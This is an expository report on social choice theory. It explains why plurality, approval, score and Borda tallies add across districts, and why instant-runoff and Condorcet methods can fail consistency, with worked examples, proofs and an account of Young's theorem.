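# Why plurality, approval and score voting add up across groups of voters, and what fails when ballots are not summed

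## Ballots, tallies and split electorates

A voting method is a rule that turns a group's ballots into a winner, or several winners if there is a tie. In large elections, officials usually count the ballots by polling place or county and then combine the counts. Plurality voting (the candidate with the most votes wins), approval voting and score voting make this easy because all three give candidates points and add them up. Other methods compare candidates two at a time, eliminate them in rounds or take the median of their grades, and counting these ballots in parts can give unexpected results. The subject belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, and took its modern form in papers that H. P. Young published in the 1970s.

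Suppose 21 people choose among three candidates, A, B and C. Twelve live in a district called North and nine in one called South. Each voter fills in a ranking, a set of ratings from 0 to 5 and a list of approved candidates. No real election would ask for all three, but here they allow every method to be applied to the same voters. Voters approve exactly the candidates they rate 3 or higher.

| Ranking | Voters in North | Voters in South | Ratings of A, B, C | Approves |
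|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 5 | 3 | 5, 1, 0 | A |
| B > A > C | 3 | 4 | 4, 5, 0 | A and B |
| C > B > A | 4 | 0 | 0, 3, 5 | B and C |
| C > A > B | 0 | 2 | 1, 0, 5 | C |

If A wins in every district under approval or score voting, the central office can declare A the winner of the whole election from those results alone. It can't do this under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate round by round. There, A wins in both North and South, but B wins the combined count of all 21 ballots.

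### How each method counts

The table above contains three of the four common kinds of ballot: a ranking, a set of ratings and a set of approved candidates. The fourth names one candidate. They carry different information. A voter with the ranking B > A > C might approve of B alone or both B and A, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, neither the ranking nor the approvals can be derived from the other.

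In plurality voting, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. If voters rank the candidates, only their first preferences are counted.

Approval voting gives one point to every candidate whom the voter has marked, and the highest total wins. Score voting, also known as range voting, adds up the ratings. (Some definitions use the average rating, which picks the same winner as long as every voter rates every candidate.)

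The Borda count works from rankings. With three candidates, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. With m candidates, first place earns m − 1 points and each lower place earns one point less than the place above it.

Plurality, approval, score and Borda are scoring rules, in which each ballot gives each candidate a fixed number of points and the highest total wins. Plurality and Borda are also positional scoring rules, because on a ranked ballot the points depend only on the candidate's position.

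Instant-runoff voting (IRV), which Americans often call ranked-choice voting, takes rankings too. In each round, every ballot counts for its highest-ranked remaining candidate, and the candidate with the fewest ballots is eliminated. The last remaining candidate wins. A count can stop early once a candidate holds more than half of the ballots, because no one can then overtake them. Australia, India, Ireland, the UK and the US all have IRV elections (de Panafieu, Durand and Lang, *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, 2026). Many of these elections let voters rank only some of the candidates, and a ballot drops out of the count once all the candidates on it have been eliminated.

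Under majority judgment, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed in 2007, voters grade the candidates, and the one with the highest median grade wins. Further rules settle ties between medians.

Here is the example under each of these methods. The numbers are those of A, B and C, in that order.

| Method | North | South | All 21 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 5, 3, 4: A wins | 3, 4, 2: B wins | 8, 7, 6: A wins |
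| Approval | 8, 7, 4: A wins | 7, 4, 2: A wins | 15, 11, 6: A wins |
| Score | 37, 32, 20: A wins | 33, 23, 10: A wins | 70, 55, 30: A wins |
| Borda | 13, 15, 8: B wins | 12, 11, 4: A wins | 25, 26, 12: B wins |
| Majority judgment (medians) | 4, 3, 0: A wins | 4, 1, 0: A wins | 4, 3, 0: A wins |
| IRV (final round) | A beats C, 8 to 4 | A beats B, 5 to 4 | B beats A, 11 to 10 |

For the four scoring rules, the last column is the sum of the two before it. The overall medians cannot be calculated from the group medians alone. B, for example, has a median of 3 in North, 1 in South and 3 overall. Under IRV, B has the fewest first preferences in North and drops out, and its three ballots all pass to A. In South, C drops out and its two ballots pass to A. In the merged count, C drops out with six ballots, but four of them come from North, where C's supporters prefer B to A.

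The choice of method matters even without districts. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives an example with five voters and three candidates. One candidate has the best average rating, another has the best median, and the third beats each of the others in a one-to-one majority vote.

### Profiles, ties and pairwise comparisons

A profile is the full collection of ballots that a group of voters casts. If P is the profile of North and Q the profile of South, then P + Q is the merged profile, here all 21 ballots. The two groups must not overlap, so nobody votes twice. Every method in the tables treats all voters alike, so only the number of ballots of each type matters.

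If three voters have the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, the candidates' positions are symmetric, so any method that favours no voter and no candidate has to declare all three winners. Zwicker (2016), in the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, lists the usual ways to handle ties: break them by a fixed order of candidates, break them at random, assume that they never happen, or let the outcome be a set. The last is the cleanest for studying merged electorates, so f(P) here denotes the set of winners that a method f picks at profile P. This set usually holds one candidate.

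The pairwise matrix is a table giving, for each pair of candidates, how many voters prefer the first to the second. For the 21 voters it looks like this:

| Voters who prefer | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10 | 15 |
| B | 11 | – | 15 |
| C | 6 | 6 | – |

Each entry in the combined matrix is the sum of the North and South entries. Five voters in North and five in South prefer A to B, so the combined entry is ten. Margins also add. The margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A's margin over B is −2 in North and +1 in South, so it is −1 overall. If all voters submit complete rankings, each row sum is a candidate's Borda score, and here the scores are 25, 26 and 12.

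A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in one-to-one majority comparisons. In the merged profile, B is the Condorcet winner, by 11 to 10 against A and by 15 to 6 against C. B is also the Condorcet winner in North alone, while A is the Condorcet winner in South. A profile has at most one Condorcet winner and may have none. The three-voter example has none, because a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. A Condorcet method is a method that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and Condorcet methods differ in how they handle such cycles. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is the smallest.

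None of the other methods in the example is guaranteed to elect a Condorcet winner. Plurality, approval, score and majority judgment all elect A from the 21 ballots, although B is the Condorcet winner. Borda and IRV happen to elect B, but in North, where B is also the Condorcet winner, IRV eliminates B first.

### Two different questions

The phone call from the districts raised two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether officials can add short district tallies and find the winner from the sum. The second is whether a candidate who wins every district also wins overall.

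Electowiki, a volunteer-written wiki about electoral methods, defines a summable voting method on its *Summability criterion* page by three conditions. Each ballot can be converted into an array of numbers whose size grows at most polynomially with the number of candidates. The arrays can be added in any order and any grouping. The sum of the arrays alone determines the winner.

Without the limit on tally size, every method in the tables would pass, because a district could always report how many ballots of each possible type it received. The number of possible complete rankings rises from six with three candidates to more than 3.6 million with ten.

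The same idea has other names in debates about election reform. The advocacy group STAR Voting lists "batch summability" and "precinct summability" as synonyms. In *Precinct Summability*, a submission to the Vermont legislature, Bristow-Johnson (2023) adds the condition that anybody should be able to work out the result from the tallies that each polling place publishes on election night.

Scoring rules pass because the array is a list of point totals. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), a study of verifiable elections, describes Borda, range and approval voting as "simple to tally by addition" and IRV as complicated to tally. Condorcet methods that need only the pairwise matrix also pass, but not all Condorcet methods do. Dodgson's method scores each candidate by the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots that would make that candidate the Condorcet winner, and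 this number cannot always be worked out from the matrix. Majority judgment passes because each district can report how many voters gave each grade to each candidate, and the overall medians can be found from the summed counts, though not from the district medians.

The pairwise matrix does not determine the IRV winner. *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems* (2026) gives two electorates with the same matrix, in which 60% prefer A to B and the other two comparisons are even. A wins under IRV in one electorate and is eliminated in the first round in the other.

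Eliminating candidates does not by itself stop a method from being summable. Nanson's method also works in rounds, dropping every candidate whose Borda score is not above the average, and Electowiki's *Summability criterion (Wikipedia version)* counts it as summable. This is because the original matrix is enough to work out Borda scores among the remaining candidates, though not first preferences among them.

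The agreement test has the name consistency. A method is consistent if, whenever two separate groups have winners in common, the merged electorate elects exactly those common winners. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, put it in symbols:

f(P + Q) = f(P) ∩ f(Q) whenever f(P) ∩ f(Q) is not empty.

If A and B tie in one district and A wins alone in another, a consistent method must elect A alone when the two districts' ballots are merged. If the districts have no winner in common, consistency does not restrict the merged result.

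This is why the two tests must be kept separate. In *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, McCune and Wilson (2025) introduce failures of consistency partly as an administrative problem, because officials cannot find an IRV winner from the precinct winners and must collect the number of ballots with each ranking centrally. IRV does impose this burden, but inconsistency does not cause it. Plurality is consistent, and precinct winners are not enough to decide a plurality election either. In the example, A wins North and B wins South, and officials need the vote totals to see that A wins 8 to 7. Condorcet methods are inconsistent, yet most of them need only one matrix from each precinct.

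| Method | What a district can send | Summable? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | votes for each candidate | yes | yes |
| Approval | approvals for each candidate | yes | yes |
| Score | sum of ratings for each candidate | yes | yes |
| Borda and other positional scoring rules | points for each candidate | yes | yes |
| Condorcet methods based on the pairwise matrix | the matrix | yes | no |
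| Majority judgment | number of each grade for each candidate | yes | no |
| IRV | number of ballots with each ranking | no | no |

Every consistent method in the table is also summable. Young's theorem largely explains this for ranked ballots, because it leaves few consistent methods other than positional scoring rules, which are summable. The consistency column agrees with Felsenthal's *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (2010), which checked 17 methods and found only plurality, approval, Borda and range voting immune to a split electorate.

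Passing both tests does not make a voting method good. Zwicker gives a profile of 303 voters in which plurality elects a candidate whom 102 voters rank first and the other 201 rank last. However these voters were divided into districts, officials would get the same result by adding the district tallies.

Consistency has several names in the literature. Young used "consistency", as do McCune and Wilson. Brandt and colleagues call it "reinforcement", Zwicker treats the two words as synonyms, and "join-consistency" also appears. When a candidate wins in each part of the electorate but loses in the whole, this is usually called the reinforcement paradox or the multiple-districts paradox. This report uses "consistency" for the property and "reinforcement paradox" for its failure.

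Many authors call a voting method "Condorcet-consistent" if it always elects the Condorcet winner. This is different from Young's consistency, which concerns merging electorates. Every Condorcet-consistent method is inconsistent in Young's sense when there are at least three candidates and enough voters.

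## Why adding points preserves a shared winner

Plurality, approval, score and Borda are all consistent, and the proof takes only a few lines. It starts from the way these methods count. Write s(x, P) for the points that candidate x receives from the ballots in profile P. Each ballot gives x a fixed number of points, whatever the other ballots say, so s(x, P) is a plain sum over ballots. If no voter belongs to both P and Q, then

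s(x, P + Q) = s(x, P) + s(x, Q).

This property is additivity. In the 21-voter example, A has 8 approvals in North and 7 in South, and therefore 15 overall.

This holds whether or not voters rank the candidates. Myerson (1995), in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, defines a scoring rule as a procedure in which each ballot assigns points to the candidates, and a ranking is one way to assign them. The definition also covers some less familiar methods that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In cumulative voting, each voter distributes a fixed number of points, say ten, among the candidates. In negative voting, each voter either gives a point to one candidate or takes a point from one.

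### The proof

Suppose the highest score in P is 60 and the highest score in Q is 50. No candidate can have more than 110 points in the merged count, so a candidate with the top score in both parts wins with exactly 110. Another candidate can tie only by also scoring 60 in P and 50 in Q, because a shortfall in one part cannot be made up in the other.

The general argument is the same. Let M be the highest score in P and N the highest score in Q.

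1. Every candidate y has s(y, P) ≤ M and s(y, Q) ≤ N, so s(y, P + Q) ≤ M + N.
2. If x wins in both parts, then s(x, P + Q) = M + N. No score can be higher, so x wins the merged election.
3. Any other winner y of the merged election must also have M + N points. Since neither part of y's score can exceed its limit, s(y, P) = M and s(y, Q) = N, so y won in both parts too.

By step 2, every common winner wins overall, and by step 3, nobody else does, so f(P + Q) = f(P) ∩ f(Q), as consistency requires. Step 2 depends on the parts sharing a winner. Without one, nobody reaches M + N, and the proof does not determine who wins.

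Step 3 deals with ties. Suppose A and B tie with 40 points each in one district, and C has 30. In another district, A and C tie with 35 each, and B has 30. Only A is a winner in both districts. The totals are 75 for A, 70 for B and 65 for C, so A wins alone.

The result extends to any number of districts. If x wins in P, Q and R, then x wins in P + Q. Since x wins in both P + Q and R, x also wins when those two groups are merged.

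*Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (2016), a study of two families of Swedish and Danish election methods, describes approval voting and plurality as "both obviously consistent" and also explains consistency geometrically. A profile can be written as a list of numbers, one for each type of ballot, and treated as a point in space. Under a scoring rule, "x has at least as many points as y" is a linear inequality in these numbers, so it holds on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The profiles that elect x lie on the correct side of all these boundaries, so they form a convex region, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Merging two groups gives the point halfway between them, doubled, and doubling every ballot changes no winner. So if two groups each elect x, the merged group does too. A method is consistent exactly when the region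 for each possible winner is convex.

Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, call consistency "the essential property of scoring functions". The converse for ranked ballots, Young's theorem, is harder to prove. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) gives a similar result for approval ballots, listing consistency among five conditions that only approval voting satisfies together.

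### Breaking ties

Real elections need one winner, so McCune and Wilson use a version of consistency for methods that always pick a single candidate. It requires that if two groups elect the same candidate, the merged group elects that candidate too. Scoring rules still satisfy this condition if officials break ties by a fixed order of the candidates. The French electoral code sets such an order by favouring the older candidate.

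Suppose both districts elect x after any ties are broken. Then x had a top score in both, so x has a top score in the merged count. By step 3, anyone who ties with x in the merged count also tied with x in each district and lost to x on age, so the same age order breaks the merged tie in favor of x.

Breaking ties by coin toss can make a shared winner lose the merged count. If A and B tie in both districts, the two district tosses might favour A and a third toss, for the merged count, might favour B. The inconsistency comes from the tosses, since A and B have equal points in all three counts.

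Using a second set of points to break ties also preserves a shared winner. For example, officials could break ties in a Borda count by the number of first preferences. Both totals add across districts, so a candidate who wins every district, whether on Borda points or on first preferences after a tie, also wins overall.

### An approval election and a score election

Here are the approvals for three candidates in two districts of 100 voters each.

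| | A | B | C | A's lead over B | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 60 | 55 | 20 | 5 | 40 |
| District 2 | 50 | 45 | 48 | 5 | 2 |
| Both | 110 | 100 | 68 | 10 | 42 |

A wins both districts and the whole, even though the runner-up changes from B in District 1 to C in District 2. C trails A by two approvals in District 2 and by 40 in District 1.

Now suppose that the same 200 people rate each candidate from 0 to 5, and that the totals are as follows.

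| | A | B | C | A's lead over B | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 320 | 310 | 140 | 10 | 180 |
| District 2 | 275 | 230 | 270 | 45 | 5 |
| Both | 595 | 540 | 410 | 55 | 185 |

The numbers are larger, but the argument is the same, because a rating of 4 is simply four points.

Every ballot's points must count towards the total. The Formula One championship works like a scoring rule in which the races are the voters and drivers earn points for their finishing positions, but in some past seasons only a driver's best few results counted. Take a made-up season of four races in which a win earns 10 points, second place 6 and sixth place 1, and only the best two results count. One driver finishes second every time. A rival wins one race in each half of the season and finishes sixth in the other. The first driver leads by 12 to 11 in each half, but the rival wins the title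 by 20 to 12. If all four results counted, the first driver would win by 24 to 22.

### Leads add

The lead of x over y in a district is x's points minus y's points there. In general, as in the lead columns of the tables, the overall lead is the sum of the district leads, some of which may be negative.

Suppose x wins the whole election. Then x's overall lead over any rival y is at least zero. That lead is the sum of x's leads over y in each part of the electorate, so those cannot all be negative, and x must beat or tie y in at least one part. The part may differ from one rival to another. This is true however the electorate is divided, whether by county, by age group, or into postal and in-person voters.

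McCune and Wilson study real elections by asking whether the ballots could be divided into two groups that both elect the same candidate, someone other than the overall winner. If so, they call the election susceptible to the reinforcement paradox. The groups need not match real districts. No election is susceptible under a scoring rule.

Because points add, each late ballot can change a lead by only a limited amount. In the approval example, A leads B by 10 and one ballot can change that lead by at most 1, so B cannot catch up if only nine ballots are uncounted. In the score example, A leads B by 55 and one ballot can change the lead by at most 5, so B cannot catch up if only ten are uncounted.

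A single additional voter is the smallest possible district. If this voter's ballot gives x more points than y, it increases the lead of x over y. So it cannot turn a win for x into a win for y. This is why scoring rules satisfy participation, the condition that voters never get a worse result by voting than by staying at home, provided that voters give more points to candidates they like better. (A voter who gives two candidates equal points can still be unlucky in a tie-break.)

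### Winning without carrying a district

In this plurality election, the two districts have no winner in common.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| District 2 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 18 | 10 |

A wins District 1, C wins District 2, and B wins overall by a wide margin. The reinforcement paradox is sometimes described as winning an election without carrying a single precinct. By that description, plurality, approval and score voting would all be subject to it, since the same numbers could be votes, approvals or ratings.

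B's overall win doesn't override a shared winner, because neither A nor C won both districts. A beats B by one vote in District 1 but loses to B by nine in District 2, while C loses to B by nine in District 1 and beats B by one in District 2. B wins when the points are added because it is a close second in both districts. This requires at least three candidates. With only two, a candidate who lost every district would have lost to the same rival each time, and so would also lose the total.

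A scoring rule can elect a candidate who comes second in every district, but not one who comes last in every district, unless all the candidates tie. The winner's total is at least the average of all the candidates' totals, so the winner must match or exceed the average score in at least one district. B, with 9 votes in each district, is above the average of 6⅓ in both.

In the real paradox, the same candidate wins in every group of voters but loses when the groups are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example for the Coombs rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last-place rankings until someone has a majority of first preferences.

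| Ranking | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 3 | 2 |
| B > C > A | 3 | 0 |
| C > A > B | 3 | 0 |
| C > B > A | 1 | 0 |
| B > A > C | 0 | 3 |

In District 1, A has four last places and the others have three each, so A is eliminated and B beats C by 6 to 4. In District 2, B has three of the five first preferences and wins immediately. In the combined count, C has eight last places, A has four and B has three, so C is eliminated and A beats B by 8 to 7. A wins the election, although B won both districts.

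Last places add up here, but they determine only who is eliminated, which changes the contest that follows. B faces C in District 1 but faces A in the combined count. The proof for scoring rules works because the totals determine the winner directly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia classes the paradox as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are pooled. The familiar examples involve rates, such as the success rates of two treatments tested on patient groups of different sizes. This reversal cannot happen with sums, because if one quantity is larger than another in every group, its total is larger too.

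### Would the same people cast the same ballots?

The proof assumes that voters would cast the same ballots however they are grouped. This is true when one election is counted in parts, because each voter fills in a ballot before officials sort the ballots into piles. But people may vote differently when the contest is different, so the assumption may fail when someone compares separate elections in two districts with a single election across both.

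Approval voting leaves a lot of room for this. A ballot is sincere if, for every candidate the voter approves, they also approve everyone they like better, so a voter who ranks three candidates has more than one sincere ballot. In 1984 the political scientist Richard Niemi objected that having several sincere ballots "almost begs the voter to think and behave strategically".

Score voters can exaggerate their ratings instead. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's five-voter example, ratings run from 0 to 4 and A beats C by 13 points to 12. One voter's true ratings are 2 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C. By changing them to 1, 0 and 4, that voter makes C win by 13 to 12. The voter still ranks the candidates in the same order, and would have no reason to exaggerate if neither A nor C had a chance of winning.

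*Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments* (2019) notes that if voters see candidates only as good or bad, with no degrees in between, an honest approval ballot is always the best one. Such voters would cast the same ballot in a district as in the whole electorate.

For everyone else, the most useful result comes from Laslier (2006), *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*. The model assumes that voters care only about who wins and know roughly how many approvals each candidate will get, and that each approval has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded. A ballot can matter only if two or more candidates are nearly tied for first place. In a large electorate all such ties are unlikely, but the expected winner is most likely to tie with the expected runner-up, and every other candidate is far more likely to tie with the expected winner than with anyone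 else. Three-way ties are too rare to matter.

The best ballot then approves every candidate you prefer to the expected winner, and approves the expected winner only if you prefer them to the expected runner-up. This is known as the Leader Rule, after Laslier's *The Leader Rule* (2009), the published version of the work. The resulting ballot is always sincere. *Heuristic Voting as Ordinal Dominance Strategies* (2018) derives the same rule by comparing how ballots do in the ties that voters consider possible, without assigning probabilities to those ties. The rule also circulates as practical advice, for example in *the leader rule in approval voting* (2026), from the personal newsletter eigenletter.

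Under the Leader Rule, ballots depend on local expectations. A voter who ranks B > A > C approves only B where A is expected to win with B second, but approves both A and B where A is expected to win with C second.

District totals from separate elections therefore need not add up to the totals of a merged election. Laslier calls a situation an equilibrium if voters' expectations lead them to cast ballots that confirm those expectations. In an equilibrium without ties, the winner's score is the share of voters who prefer the winner to the runner-up, and every other candidate's score is the share who prefer that candidate to the winner. The pairs being compared can differ between districts, so adding the scores would make little sense.

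The shared winner often still wins after the districts merge. Laslier proves that the winner of such an equilibrium is always the Condorcet winner. If two districts each reach an equilibrium that elects x, a majority in each prefers x to any given rival. These margins add, so x is also the Condorcet winner of the merged electorate. If one rival comes closer to x than all the others, the merged election has a single equilibrium, and x wins it, even though every ballot might have changed.

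This argument fails if a district has no Condorcet winner, because then there is no equilibrium without ties. Here is an example with 900 voters who all follow the Leader Rule.

| District | Ranking | Voters | Approves in separate elections | Approves in a merged election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A > B > C | 210 | A and B | A |
| 1 | B > C > A | 200 | B | B and C |
| 1 | C > A > B | 190 | C | A and C |
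| 2 | A > B > C | 100 | A | A |
| 2 | B > A > C | 200 | B | B |

In District 1, voters expect C to win with B second, but B wins with 410 approvals to 210 for A and 190 for C. In District 2, voters correctly expect B to beat A, and B wins by 200 to 100. If the districts merge, voters correctly expect A to win with B second, and A gets 500 approvals to 400 for B and 390 for C. Nobody's preferences have changed, but all 600 voters in District 1 change their ballots.

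Adding up the ballots from the separate elections would still elect B, with 610 approvals to 310 for A, as the proof requires, but voters cast different ballots in the merged election. The forecast in District 1 was bound to be wrong. Majorities there prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so any forecast of a clear winner prompts some voters to vote in a way that defeats that candidate. If a new poll followed each round of voting, the lead would pass from C to B to A and back to C.

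Under approval voting, voters responding to repeated polls may never reach an equilibrium, even if one exists. Laslier cites an example by Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn, two early advocates of approval voting, in which voters cycle through the same choices although a Condorcet winner exists. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020) gives further examples to show how "very far from straightforward" approval voting can be when all ballots are sincere.

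This does not change the counting result. However the ballots actually cast are divided, a candidate who loses overall cannot win every part. It does rule out the stronger claim that two towns that would each elect A on their own must also elect A together. But no method can guarantee that if voters respond to local forecasts. Under plurality, a supporter of a third candidate may switch to one of the two front runners, who can differ from town to town. Voters who rank candidates can also gain by misreporting their preferences.

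Real voters also may not behave as Laslier's model assumes. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) reports a behavioural experiment in which people cast approval ballots to fill several seats without knowing how others would vote. The results suggested that participants used various rules of thumb to decide whom to approve, and that some of these rules served them badly.

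## Young's theorem: which ranked-ballot rules are consistent

Adding up fixed points makes a rule consistent. For ranked ballots, Young proved in 1975 that only positional scoring rules are consistent, given three mild conditions.

The theorem covers rules that pick at least one winner from any profile of complete rankings, with any number of voters. The three conditions are as follows.

- Anonymity: only the number of voters with each ranking matters, so two voters could exchange ballots without changing the result.
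- Neutrality: if all voters exchange the names of two candidates on their ballots, those candidates exchange places in the result.
- Continuity: a large enough group outweighs a small one. For any profiles P and Q, f(nP + Q) ⊆ f(P) once n is large enough, where nP means n copies of P. The small group Q can choose among the tied winners of P, but it cannot elect anyone else.

A rule that meets these conditions is consistent if and only if it is a positional scoring rule.

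The points can be any real numbers and need not decrease from the top of the ballot to the bottom. A rule that gives a point for each last place elects the candidate whom the most voters rank last, yet it satisfies all four conditions. So does a rule that gives everyone zero points and always declares a tie. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, points out that a further condition is needed to exclude points that rise towards the bottom, such as monotonicity, which prevents a voter from hurting a candidate by moving them up.

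The theorem also requires an unlimited number of voters, because continuity and the proof both involve copying profiles many times. Brandt and colleagues found a Condorcet method for three candidates that avoids the reinforcement paradox with up to seven voters. It is not a positional scoring rule, since no such rule is a Condorcet method. With eight voters, every Condorcet method can produce the paradox.

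### Smith, Young and two meanings of "consistency"

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, only a dictatorship meets a short list of reasonable conditions for combining rankings. A year later Kenneth May showed that, with two candidates, majority rule is the only method that is anonymous, neutral and monotone. Young wrote in 1975 that Arrow's result "leaves open the problem of defining what can be done" with three or more.

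J. H. Smith published the first characterisation of scoring rules in 1973, for rules that output a ranking of all the candidates instead of a set of winners. Young gave a shorter proof of a similar result in 1974, characterised the Borda count the same year, and proved the version for sets of winners in 1975. Smith called consistency "separability", and Ben Fine and Kit Fine, who studied the same property in 1974, called it "elimination". *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 1997) surveys more than forty characterisations.

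For rules that output rankings, authors use "consistency" for two conditions of different strength. The stronger one applies to each pair of candidates. If both groups rank A at least as high as B, the merged group must too, and it must rank A strictly above B if either group does. Smith and Young used this condition in their theorems for rankings, and *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) also calls it consistency. The weaker condition, ranking consistency, applies only if the two groups produce the same complete ranking.

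Suppose one district's result is A, B, C and another's is C, A, B. The stronger condition requires the merged result to place A above B, while ranking consistency requires nothing because the two results differ.

*Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2018) calls the stronger condition "consistency" and the weaker one "reinforcement". Merlin's survey uses "consistency" for both. *Bivariate Scoring Rules* (Lederer, 2024) uses "reinforcement" for rules that may output several tied rankings, and requires the merged group to choose exactly the rankings that both groups chose. Kemeny's rule, which outputs the ranking closest to the ballots, satisfies only the weaker condition, so calling it "consistent" in that sense does not contradict the theorem.

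### How the proof works

For example, suppose every voter ranks the candidates either A > B > C or B > C > A. First place earns 1 point, second place earns t points, with t between 0 and 1, and last place earns nothing. If 100 voters have the first ranking and y have the second, A has 100 points and B has 100t + y, so they tie when y = 100(1 − t).

| Rule | Value of t | B > C > A voters needed to tie with 100 A > B > C voters |
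|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 100 |
| Borda | ½ | 50 |
| Antiplurality (fewest last places wins) | 1 | 0 |

So someone who could see only the winners could work out t by finding where A and B tie. The proof does the same for an unknown rule, finding the boundaries between winners and working out the points from them.

An anonymous rule depends only on how many voters cast each ballot, so a profile can be written as a list of ballot counts. If the rankings are listed in the order A > B > C, A > C > B, B > A > C, B > C > A, C > A > B, C > B > A, then North from the 21-voter example is (5, 0, 3, 0, 0, 4), South is (3, 0, 4, 0, 2, 0), and the merged profile is their sum, (8, 0, 7, 0, 2, 4).

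By consistency, merging two copies of a profile gives the same winners, so only the share of ballots with each ranking matters. Consistency also means that adding one ballot of each ranking doesn't change the winners, because by neutrality all the candidates tie in that six-ballot profile.

By consistency, the profiles that elect A alone form a convex region, as the previous section explained, and so do those that elect B alone. The two regions cannot overlap, so a standard result in geometry gives a flat boundary that separates them. The equation of this boundary has one number for each ranking, which Myerson calls a balance. Under Borda, for example, A > B > C has a balance of +1 for A over B, and B > C > A has a balance of −2, so 100 ballots of the first kind and 50 of the second give a total balance of zero. By continuity, A is a winner if and only if its total balance against every rival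 is at least zero.

So far each pair of candidates has its own set of balances. For these to come from points, the balance of A over B must be A's points minus B's points on every ballot, and the same must hold for all other pairs. Myerson shows why it must. If it did not, some change in the ballots would put A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Neutrality and consistency together guarantee that there is a profile in which exactly these three tie. If we copy that profile many times and then make the change, continuity ensures that only A, B or C can win. But each of them now loses to one of the others, so nobody wins, which is impossible because the rule always picks someone.

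Neutrality also means that the points cannot depend on the candidates' names, because renaming the candidates on every ballot renames the winners in the same way. On a ranked ballot, the points can therefore depend only on the candidates' positions.

For rules that output rankings, Young's 1974 proof establishes the role of positions more directly. If A and B have the same number of first places, second places and so on, they must tie. Merlin shows how to build any such profile by adding and subtracting two kinds of small block.

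- The ballots A > C > B and B > C > A form a block that stays the same if A and B exchange names, so neither can rank above the other.
- The ballots A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B form a block that stays the same if A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A. If A ranked above B, then B would rank above C and C above A, which no ranking allows.

Under a consistent rule, if A and B tie in each of two groups of voters, they also tie when the groups are combined. The comparison of A and B therefore depends only on how much more often A holds each position than B does. With ten candidates, the comparison requires only nine of these differences, instead of 3,628,800 counts, one for each possible ranking.

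### Dropping one condition at a time

Each of the four conditions excludes some rules that satisfy the others.

| Condition dropped | A rule that becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Continuity | Plurality with ties broken by Borda scores |
| Neutrality | Plurality with extra weight for votes for one candidate |
| Anonymity | Plurality weighted by the number of shares each voter owns |
| Consistency | Minimax |

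Plurality with ties broken by Borda score violates continuity. Suppose one voter ranks A > B > C and another ranks B > C > A. A and B tie on first preferences, and B wins the tie-break by 3 Borda points to 2. B also wins with a million copies of this pair, but one more A > B > C voter makes A the winner, by 1,000,001 first preferences to 1,000,000.

Without continuity, the anonymous, neutral and consistent rules are exactly the scoring rules and the composite scoring rules. A composite rule breaks ties in one set of points by a second set, breaks any remaining ties by a third, and so on. In the proof, continuity forces A and B to tie everywhere on the boundary where their balance is exactly zero. Without it, a rule can treat that boundary as a smaller space and divide it with another flat boundary. Each division removes at least one dimension, so a composite rule for m candidates never needs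 more than m − 1 sets of points.

Myerson gives an example in which each voter names one of three candidates, and a vote counts for 1, √2 or √3 points depending on the candidate. Points still add, so the rule is consistent and continuous, but it is not neutral because it favours the third candidate over the other two. Two candidates who both have votes can never tie, because no ratio of whole numbers equals √2, √3 or √3/√2.

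Without neutrality, a consistent and continuous rule might not be a scoring rule. In another of Myerson's examples, four candidates stand and each voter casts a red, yellow or blue ballot. Candidate 2 needs at least twice as many blue ballots as red to match candidate 1. Candidate 3 needs twice as many red as yellow to match candidate 2, and candidate 1 needs twice as many yellow as blue to match candidate 3. With 30 ballots of each colour, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. No set of points could produce this cycle. Candidate 4 wins whenever the colours are close to balanced, so candidates 1, 2 and 3 never all tie for first place, and the rule avoids the contradiction in the proof.

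**Anonymity.** At a shareholders' meeting, each ballot may count once for every share that the voter owns. The weighted points still add, so the method is consistent. A much less democratic rule is consistent too: elect the favourite of the oldest voter present. If the oldest voters in two groups have the same favourite, then that candidate also wins when the groups merge, because one of those two voters is the oldest of all. (Continuity involves copying voters, so it makes little sense unless voters are interchangeable.)

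**Consistency.** Dropping this condition admits most of the other familiar methods, including minimax, which is anonymous, neutral and continuous.

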